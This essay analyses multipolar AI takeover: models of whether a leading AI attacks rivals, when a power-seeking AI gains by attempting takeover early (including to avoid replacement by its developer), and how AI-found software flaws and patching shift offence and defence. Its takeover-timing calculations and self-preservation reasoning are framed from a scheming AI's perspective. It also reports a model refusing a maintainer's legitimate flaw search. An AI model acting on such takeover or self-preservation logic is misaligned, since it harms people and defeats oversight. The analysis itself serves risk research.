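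Uncertainty about rivals lowers p. If the leader cannot tell how well the follower has protected itself, p might drop from 0.92 to 0.6, and the leader would then attack only in the first situation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what each AI knows about the others' capabilities. They acknowledge that this could backfire if AI systems can bargain, because rivals that misjudge each other's strength find it harder to agree on terms.

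The follower has an easier decision because a failed defence leaves it no worse off than no defence. It should therefore defend if it has any chance of finishing in time. This assumes that the burden of defending is small compared with the harm of being destroyed, which seems reasonable.

Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view of the leader's choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The classic argument that a misaligned AI would seize power assumes that it could do so very easily, in many ways and with almost no risk. That makes p close to 1 in the inequality above, so F hardly matters and victory only has to be slightly better than peace. If p is substantially lower, the choice depends on how bad failure would be for the AI and what it could achieve peacefully. Carlsmith adds that an AI may dislike some of the steps a plan requires, such as deceiving people. With hundreds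 of possible plans, it could find one that avoids those steps, but with only two or three it might not.

### Uncertain positions and many rivals

Later versions of the model let either system attack or defend. The follower's earliest attack comes at LT + TT + AT and the leader's earliest defence at TT + DT, so the follower can win only if

LT + AT < DT

If the follower is seven days behind and needs ten days to attack, its attack can succeed only if the leader needs more than 17 days to defend itself. The follower would also be undefended while it prepared its attack, and the leader could strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the follower will usually defend and the leader will usually attack, because for the leader a failed attack is roughly as good as a successful defence. Their conclusion about the leader depends heavily on that comparison, since defending would look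 much better if a failed attack united several rivals against the leader.

A system that does not know whether it is the leader has more reason to be careful. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. A system that is certain it leads expects to win, because its attack would take two months and its rival would need seven to catch up and build a defence. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is six months behind, its chance of winning falls to at most about half. If it is behind, attacking uses up time it needed for its own defence. Developers keep their best models private for months, so this kind of uncertainty could be common.

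Additional rivals make it even harder for the leader to disable them all, because it must meet the condition AT < LT + DT for each one. If it has a 0.92 chance of defeating each rival and the outcomes are independent, it defeats all five of five rivals with probability 0.92^5, or 0.66, and all ten of ten with probability 0.43. Preparing many attacks at once also takes longer. But the outcomes are not independent if the rivals run on the same base model or the same software, since one flaw may expose all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour variety among AI systems, though they note that it could make alignment harder, because a method that works on one design may fail on another.

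*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic about a world of many AGIs, describing it as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a similar game with four language models. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. War broke out in 65% of games with two agents and 81.3% of games with three.

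A third player adds one more agent that could attack, but this does not explain the whole increase. Chupilkin's counts imply that 49% of the agents attacked in two-agent games and 62% in three-agent games, so each agent was also more likely to attack. When two agents could exchange public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell to 42.5%. But the agents had no way to defend themselves, and the worst outcome for an agent was to do nothing while another attacked. The experiment therefore shows how extra rivals may affect agents when attack is their only protection, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect extra rivals to make agents put more effort into defence.

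### If attacks can fail or wear off

The simple model treats every attack as a certain success or a certain failure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest borrowing a more realistic rule from the economics of conflict. If the leader spends computing power C1 on the conflict and the follower spends C2, the leader might win with probability

C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. A leader that spends twice as much wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 89% of the time if m is 3.

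Under this rule, both the size of the capability gap and the shape of takeoff matter. In an example from Bostrom, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three months to do the rest. When the project finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model, a six-month lead has the same effect whatever the shape of takeoff. Bostrom's version seems more plausible, because a much more capable attacker should need less time to attack, and a defence that would stop an equal may not stop it.

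The assumption of a single round leaves out the possibility that a real leader could try again after a failed attack. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the other systems would also learn from each failure which weaknesses to fix and which system to guard against, so the chance of success per attempt would probably not stay at 5%.

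An attack might also succeed without disabling a rival for good. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes the related point that sabotage between countries works only if it prevents the other side from developing the AI. A developer can keep copies of its model offline, and a model with public weights exists on machines around the world. An attack that destroys six months of a rival's work puts the rival six months further behind but does not end the contest. That delay could still be enough for a leader whose capability is growing at an accelerating rate, because the leader could use those months to prepare a stronger attack.

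Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that one state could easily eliminate another's AI programme. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. They think either country might still take that risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

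States can also act before any AI finishes its takeoff, which the model leaves out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance. The side that is behind would then strike first. Takeoff time would matter again, because a slow takeoff gives others more time to notice and interfere.

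Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption that AI systems will not bargain by citing the political scientist James Fearon. He argued that rational parties may fight when each has private information and reasons to lie about it, or when they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Both conditions could hold between AI systems. If the follower hands over computing power in return for peace, the leader becomes stronger and has even more reason to attack later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between AI and people, where he expects both problems to be especially likely. But the assumption is too strong as a general rule. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade might lead the leader to keep its agreements, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

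### Whether months would be enough

In a close race the leader might have only a few months, and many routes to dominance take longer. Political influence builds over election cycles that last years. Buying up the world's chips or hiring away a rival's staff would take a huge sum of money, which the leader would have to earn while competing against AI almost as good as its own. Physical attacks have to be prepared in secret, while defenders can work openly. Sabotage through computer networks is probably the fastest option, but a rival a few months behind would have nearly equal AI searching for intruders.

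*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that even a leader able to break into a rival's systems would need time to take full control of them. As a historical comparison, it cites the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but was not far enough ahead overall for this to make it dominant. A world with several advanced systems would probably also be better at defending itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects such a world to have much more sophisticated ways of detecting and stopping dangerous AI behaviour, some of them based on AI.

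Others think such obstacles would not stop a superintelligence. The campaign group PauseAI holds in *AI takeover* that a superintelligence's takeover attempt would probably succeed and would be permanent. Rendall and colleagues warn that people assessing whether a superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. People can list only the slow routes to power that they have thought of, and a superintelligence might find a faster one.

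The gorilla comparison gives people good reason to doubt that they could resist a superintelligence. It is less persuasive about one AI defeating another, because a follower a few months behind may be almost as intelligent as the leader. The comparison applies to the follower only if those months produce an enormous gap in ability. An article in AI Frontiers argues that a few months could produce such a gap if a country fully automated its AI research. The article responds to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage while their AI capabilities were only months apart.

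At roughly the present pace of progress, a leader a few months ahead would struggle to disable every serious rival before they could respond. If AI sped up AI research as much as it does in *AI 2027*, there would be much less reason to doubt that the leader could act in time, because its rivals' defences would be years out of date.

### Why rivalry could force an early attempt

Rivals also limit how long a power-seeking AI can prepare an attack. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the leader must attack before the follower's defence is ready, which happens LT + DT (the lag plus the defence time) after the leader's takeoff ends. If the lag is seven days and the defence time is three, a leader that needs thirty days to prepare a reliable attack must either make do with ten or give up.

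The same pressure applies over years. Suppose an AI's attempt to seize power would succeed today with probability P = 1%, and P doubles every year as the AI grows stronger. Meanwhile, the number N of equally strong contenders grows by half each year, and each has the same chance of ending up on top. The AI's chance of final victory is P/N, which grows by a third each year, so it gains by waiting until P reaches 100%, in nearly seven years. If instead P grows by half each year and N doubles, P/N shrinks by a quarter each year. The AI's best chance is then to act immediately, even though the attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

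An AI may also lose its chance without any rival attacking it. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training could change an AI's goals, or its developer could drop it in favour of a newer model. Such an AI would have to weigh how fast its goals might change against how fast its chances improve. In the slower-growing population above, a 30% yearly risk of replacement multiplies the yearly factor for waiting by 0.7, lowering it from 1.33 to 0.93, so the AI would no longer gain by waiting.

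These calculations compare attacking now with attacking later and leave out the option of never attacking. If failure is worth 0 to an AI, a 1% chance of success is worth taking only if victory is more than a hundred times as valuable as the best peaceful alternative. A reply to *Can the AI afford to wait* makes this objection, noting that people with unusual goals seldom consider taking over the world. An AI could trade, negotiate or openly admit that its values differ from those of humans. The argument for early attempts is strongest for an AI that expects its developer to replace it whatever it does. Peace is then worth little more to it than failure, so even a tiny chance of success may justify an attempt.

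An AI could also attempt a takeover too early because it overestimates its abilities. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World* (2023) assumes that progress stays fairly gradual and that there are at least as many different leading AIs as there were in 2023. Some of these AIs will judge their own abilities better than others, so one that wrongly believes it can take over the world is likely to appear before one that actually can.

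Such a mistake is more likely when there are more systems. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success, and each AI attacks if it puts its chances above 50%. If the AIs' estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, only about 2.3% will be overconfident enough to attack. Among fifty AIs with independent errors, however, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. Fifty copies of one model would probably share the same error, so they would add much less risk of this kind than fifty different models.

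People who replied to *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how rational such systems would be. One expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to reason quite well, even if weaker systems acted recklessly. Another answered that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals, because training may never have tested that ability. If weak systems do act too early, their failures could reveal flaws in time for developers to fix them, but only if somebody recognises a failed attempt instead of dismissing it as an ordinary software fault.

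## Finding and patching vulnerabilities before an attacker does

An AI that tries to disable its rivals through computer networks needs vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse software. An aligned AI that arrived first could search for these flaws and help people patch them. A hostile system that came later might then find little to exploit, even if it was more capable. The first system's head start would then protect other systems instead of threatening them.

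Companies began trying a modest version of this in 2026, when AI models became able to find thousands of serious flaws. AI has so far found flaws much faster than people fix them, so whether this works depends largely on what happens after a flaw is found.

### A model of the search

Suppose some software contains N flaws. An attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and a defender finds each with probability d, independently of the attacker. If the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker can use it, the expected number of usable flaws is

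Na(1 − d)

If both sides search equally well, so that a = d = p, this becomes Np(1 − p). With 1,000 flaws, that is 90 flaws at p = 0.1, 250 at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 0.9. Better search tools help the attacker at first, because when each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones. Once both can find most of the flaws, the defender has usually fixed whatever the attacker finds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, derived an equivalent formula. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort. They asked how it changes as both sides invest more. For software flaws, and for armies trying to break through a front line, they concluded that growing investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker goes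 around it, so a wall along the whole border protects much more than twice as well. For missile attacks on a ship, however, they concluded that more missiles on both sides would probably keep favouring the attacker, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them.

Their formula assumes that the two searches are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The assumption that nobody adds flaws is the least realistic, since developers write new code every day. If developers add 100 flaws a month and defenders remove 10% of existing flaws each month, the total settles at about 1,000. Doubling the number of new flaws each month doubles that total. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated search to favour defence decisively only if defenders could find most of their flaws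 and outpace the arrival of new ones.

Finding a flaw is also not the same as fixing it. If the defender fixes only a share f of its finds in time, the number of usable flaws becomes

Na(1 − fd)

When a = 0.5, an attacker facing no defender would have 500 flaws. A defender with d = 0.9 reduces that to 50 if f = 1, but only to 410 if f = 0.2. Finding 90% of the flaws but fixing only a fifth of those found therefore reduces the attacker's total by 18%.

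Slow repair can also prevent the later phase that favours defenders. When both sides search equally well, the number of usable flaws is Np(1 − fp), which peaks at p = 1/(2f). If f is 0.5 or less, the number keeps rising until p = 1, so every improvement in search helps the attacker.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all its finds | Usable flaws if it fixes a fifth of them |
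|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 738 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows N, a or d for real software. But they show why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations with outdated security, treats the result as holding only if companies invest in defence.

The chance of a successful attack depends on how usable flaws combine, not only on how many there are. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step on a path must work, but the attacker needs only one working path. Suppose a path needs flaws in three separate layers of protection, and each layer has a usable flaw 10% of the time. A single path then has a 0.1% chance of working, but with 1,000 independent paths, the chance that at least one works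 is 63%. Extra layers of protection help a great deal against a single path, but much less when an attacker can easily try thousands.

### From discovery to installation

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical.

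Somebody then has to check whether each reported flaw is real. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model rated as serious. They judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

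False reports are a burden because anyone can generate one with a single prompt, but an expert has to spend time disproving it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, maintainers mostly saw AI-written bug reports as unwanted "slop".

By convention, the finder then discloses the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and had another 827 confirmed ones still to report. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

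They had patched 75 of the 530. Mozilla was much faster with its Firefox browser. It had fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 with help from an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's developers.) Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities from all sources in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

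Mozilla owns its code, employs a security team and put other work aside. Businesses that fix their own code are also quick. Anthropic's customers used its Claude Security product, which runs on less capable public models, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers, so f is probably close to 1 for some software and close to 0 for other software that is just as widely used. This variation supports the doubt in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that an overall verdict on whether cyberspace favours attackers or defenders would be useful.

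A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Browsers can update themselves, but a flaw in a shared software library may be in thousands of products, and the maker of each one has to adopt the new version. The number of patches is also growing. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, included more than five times its usual number in one release.

Organisations have good reason to test patches before installing them, because fixing one flaw can break something else. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update changed how the product detected attacks rather than patching a flaw, but it shows the damage an untested change can do when it reaches millions of machines at once. Anthropic still advises organisations to shorten their testing. It also recommends protections that don't depend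 on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

### Why counts of fixes differ

By November, critics and Anthropic were reporting very different numbers of fixes from Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and Garrity wrote this analysis too. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the same total but lists 629 as patched.

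| Source and date | Fixed | Total | Share | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | 75 | 530 | 14% | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers |
| Anthropic, November | 629 | 5,087 | 12% | Flaws of any severity reported to maintainers, most of them without outside review |
| Anthropic, November | 629 | 37,966 | 1.7% | Every suspected flaw, reported or not |
| VulnCheck, November | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% | Every suspected flaw, reported or not |

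The largest total counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before review. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, including flaws that others already knew about and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers had received reports on only 5,087 findings, so the 0.6% figure reflects Anthropic's backlog at least as much as the maintainers' speed.

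The two numbers for fixes come from different parts of Anthropic's site. The 629 is the dashboard's count of reported flaws that maintainers have since patched. The 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in a public ledger, which reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. That delay may explain part of the gap, but Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected careless record-keeping. The trend also depends on which count is used, since the dashboard gained 208 fixes between the September and November counts while the ledger gained 15.

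Both counts probably miss some fixes. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by scanning the code. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a catalogue entry doesn't prove that a patch exists. Many reports are also recent. But neither count measures how many users have installed the patches.

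Even the more favourable November figure is low. If f is 0.12 in the earlier example, 446 of the attacker's 500 flaws remain usable. The share should rise as maintainers work through the reports, unless new ones keep arriving faster than they can handle them. In October, Anthropic launched a service that sends findings to projects that ask for them and leaves more of the checking to the maintainers, which may add to their work. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, accepted six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine.

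AI can speed up fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Testing that a patch breaks nothing is still slow, and an overloaded maintainer has to review an AI-written patch as carefully as any other.

### When a hint is enough

Private disclosure gives maintainers time only if attackers cannot work out the flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how short that time has become. In August a user of Claude Fable found a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, and reported it privately. Before studying the details, Madhavapeddy pointed an AI agent at the code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. The agent found several related flaws and showed in less than a minute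 that one could be exploited on a test server. Madhavapeddy later posted a proposed fix for public review. Within about ten minutes, requests that matched the flaw were reaching Madhavapeddy's own website.

Automated scans hit public websites all the time, so one site's logs are not proof that somebody was reacting to the fix. The test with the agent is stronger evidence, and its result is consistent with an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without them.

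Madhavapeddy also cites figures showing that the first attack on a flaw came an average of about 63 days after the patch in 2018–19 and now comes an average of seven days before it. This average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

If hints spread, a defender that finds flaws without fixing them can make matters worse. Let h be the chance that an attacker learns of a flaw the defender has found but not yet fixed. The number of usable flaws is then

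N[a(1 − d) + hd(1 − f)]

With a = 0.5, d = 0.9 and f = 0.2 as before, and h = 0.9, the attacker has 698 usable flaws, compared with 500 if the defender had never looked. The search does more good than harm only if f is above 1 − a/h, which is about 0.44 here. In practice, h should be much lower than 0.9 for flaws that stay private. Anthropic at first publishes only a digital fingerprint of each finding, and names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. But open-source maintainers often have to discuss a fix in public, and the risk rises sharply when they do.

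### How often others find the same flaw

The models so far assume that the attacker and defender search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, patching becomes more effective, because the defender fixes more of the flaws the attacker would have used. Suppose an attacker finds 500 of 1,000 flaws and a defender also finds 500. With independent searches and prompt fixes, the attacker is left with 250 usable flaws. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws the attacker found, only 50 remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that correlated discoveries favour the defender, and they thought automated tools might increase the correlation.

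Older evidence suggested that attackers and defenders find few of the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so finding and fixing flaws did little to reduce the attackers' supply. Katie Moussouris, who has run programmes that pay people to report flaws, later presented a model in which attackers' and defenders' finds overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. If those are shares of the attacker's finds, an attacker with 500 flaws would still have 455 after prompt patching in young software, or 496 in mature software. The same article argues that paying people to build better search tools would reduce the attackers' supply faster than paying for individual flaws.

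AI tools seem to have considerably increased how often researchers independently find the same bugs. The security team for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, has found that several researchers discover the same bugs with AI at about the same time, often on the same day (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that duplicate reports had made its private security list almost unmanageable. According to Tom's Hardware, the project now asks people to treat AI-found bugs as public from the start because Torvalds considers them "pretty much by definition not secret".

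The Glasswing records contain similar cases. VulnCheck describes one in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic's report arrived. Anthropic marks findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same bug, so VulnCheck seems to have misread the label when its November article treated about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that others are finding the bugs first.

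All this evidence comes from people who report the flaws they find, many of whom use the same few models. Attackers don't report theirs, and the flaws they find may overlap less with those defenders find. A hostile AI with a different design could find flaws that the popular models miss, and if every defender uses those models, the same flaws will stay open everywhere. Mozilla is optimistic. It has found no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, and an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. Mozilla expects this to continue as long as people can understand the code, but warns that AI-written software could become too complex for that.

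### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the algorithms, however carefully written. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected. The companies informed the US government and are withholding their methods.

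They had a different policy for less dangerous discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December discovery does concern algorithms now in use, as Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed in Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, saw no immediate threat, and expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

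How long it remains so depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI both made theirs in "recent months", so if they found the same weaknesses, the first company had them to itself for months at most. In their statement they don't say whether the weaknesses were the same, and they are keeping the exact dates secret. The case is good evidence that more than one laboratory can now make discoveries of this kind, but it does not give a rate of rediscovery.

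A rough calculation shows why the number of capable laboratories matters. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance per month of finding a given weakness. One other laboratory would have a 26% chance of finding it within six months. With five others, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is 79%. Over four years, even a single other laboratory would have a 91% chance.

Four years is realistic because an ordinary patch can't fix a mathematical weakness, so every organisation has to replace the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Replacing the algorithm also won't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded under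 the old encryption and can decrypt later.

### Early access for defenders

Developers have responded to these risks by giving defenders the strongest tools first. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, mostly ones where it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An industry letter described in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) called the period before attackers catch up the "defenders' window".

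That window is a lag time, like the one between a leading AI and its follower. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and OpenAI announced Astra's cyber rating about three months later. But OpenAI is a careful competitor, and the window closes only when attackers get such a model. Open-weight models trail the leaders by about seven months on Epoch's general index. If the lag is the same in cybersecurity, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear around the end of 2026. Maintainers who take two weeks to fix each serious flaw cannot clear a backlog of thousands by then.

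Early access also excludes most defenders. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organisations had them in June. When Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for flaws related to the one in cohttp, the model refused because Madhavapeddy was not part of Glasswing. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro did the job. An attacker could have used DeepSeek too, so in that case Anthropic's safeguard delayed the maintainer without protecting the software.

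Defenders who do have access can also lose it, as the US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

### Whether cheap defence wins

In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI researcher Richard Socher argues that cheaper intelligence favours defenders, although most people assume it favours attackers, who need to succeed only once. Suppose a system has a large but finite number of possible routes of attack, and closing each one costs c. A defender with budget B can close B/c of them. As AI makes c smaller, B/c eventually exceeds the number of routes, so the defender can close them all, and attackers then gain nothing from cheaper attacks.

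For example, if a system has 10,000 attack routes, a defender with $1 million can close a tenth of them at $1,000 per route, or all of them at $100. Socher accepts that the argument fails if there are infinitely many routes, or if attackers' costs fall and defenders' costs don't. He expects defenders to have larger budgets than attackers in most cases. He also thinks open-source AI helps defenders, because with the same models as attackers they can predict what the attackers will try.

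The Glasswing figures show one way defenders' costs can stay high. AI has made it cheap to find a flaw, but people still have to review, test and install the patch. If that human work costs $400 per route, the same $1 million closes at most 2,500 routes, even if AI is free. Socher's limit is reachable only if AI takes over most of this work too. Defenders also have separate budgets. A small water company cannot spend a large bank's security budget, though it benefits when the bank pays to fix software they both use.

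Socher extends the argument to biology, where he imagines a superintelligence modelling every possible pathogen and preparing vaccines or treatments before an outbreak. The argument is much less convincing here, because a software patch can reach millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people willing to take it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

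Attackers can also get into computer systems by deceiving people, and software patches don't stop people from trusting a plausible message. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has modelled phishing, which tricks people with false messages, separately from the discovery of flaws and the race to patch them. A generic phishing message costs so little to send that it is profitable even if only a few recipients believe it. AI can help by checking what people are about to do. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls. The bank has to keep up this kind of defence for as long as it makes transfers, because each one needs checking.

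### Patches and the balance of power

A developer that finds a flaw in shared software and publishes a patch protects its competitors as well as itself. OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers all use open-source code that Anthropic has scanned. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, such patches lengthen the leader's attack time and shorten the follower's defence time. Both changes make it harder for the leader to disable its competitors, so a leader that patches widely gives up some of its ability to become dominant. The patches would also protect a hostile AI's servers, which is a drawback if people later need to shut it down.

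The leader could instead keep the flaws to itself. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, modelled this choice for countries, which can share what they know about vulnerabilities to protect themselves or keep it for attacks. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 5 to its finder as a weapon, but the finder would lose 100 if a rival discovered the flaw and struck first. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is below 5%. In Moussouris's model, the overlap is 0.8% for mature software, so the finder gains by keeping the secret, and 9% for young software, so it gains by publishing a patch. If AI tools now lead several researchers to the same bug on the same day, secrecy has become much riskier.

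This reasoning fails if the finder can protect itself without protecting anyone else. A company can quietly repair its own copy of a program and leave everybody else's vulnerable. It could also move to new cryptographic algorithms while its rivals still rely on old ones that it knows how to break. Anthropic and OpenAI instead told the US government and publicly urged everyone to change. But for some time two companies and a few governments have known of weaknesses that affect everybody else, and outsiders have to trust them not to use that knowledge. The involvement of at least two rival companies gives some protection against abuse, because neither can count on being the only one that knows.

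Slow installation of patches creates a different route to dominance. If most of the danger comes from machines whose owners never install patches, an AI defender allowed to update those machines itself could do far more good. It would need access to every computer, the right to change the software on it and a way to deal with owners who refuse. Whatever its original purpose, a system with those powers could also disable any rival's computers. If nobody could take the powers back, the system would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, as would a group of defensive AIs that held them jointly.

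Less complete forms of protection leave more independence. When many separate software makers issue automatic updates, each has power only over its own product, and an owner who distrusts one can often switch to another. Someone who finds a vulnerability and releases a public patch that anyone can inspect gains no lasting control. These arrangements will leave some machines unprotected, so they suit a world in which a successful attack does limited damage. If a single unpatched data centre could let a hostile AI take over everything else, people would have a much stronger reason to accept a central defender, and much less chance of keeping many independent systems.

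## Alliances, bargains and mergers among AI systems

If no AI system can disable all the others, several of comparable strength will survive, but they may not stay independent. Weaker systems could ally against the strongest, which would tend to preserve a multipolar world. Or all the systems could agree on a joint plan and carry it out. People would then in effect face a single agent, even though no system had defeated another.

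### Balancing against the leader

States have often joined forces against a state that was growing too strong. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia had many quarrels, but they fought together against Napoleon because none could safely face France alone. AI systems, or the companies and governments that run them, would have a similar reason to combine. A leader that grows a little faster than everyone else could defeat its rivals one at a time, and any rival that plans ahead can foresee this.

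Suppose three systems hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the total power, counting computing power, money and anything else that helps in a conflict. With m = 3, the contest rule from the economics of conflict gives these chances of victory:

| Conflict | Power on each side | Chance that the largest system wins |
|---|---|---|
| Largest against middle | 40 to 35 | 60% |
| Largest against smallest | 40 to 25 | 80% |
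| Largest against both | 40 to 60 | 23% |

The smallest system is better off containing the leader than destroying it. If it helped the middle system destroy the leader and they divided the leader's power equally, it would have 45% of the total against a single rival's 55%. Helping the leader destroy the middle system and dividing its power equally would leave the smallest with 42.5% against 57.5%. It is safest while all three survive, so it has reason to defend whichever of the other two comes under attack.

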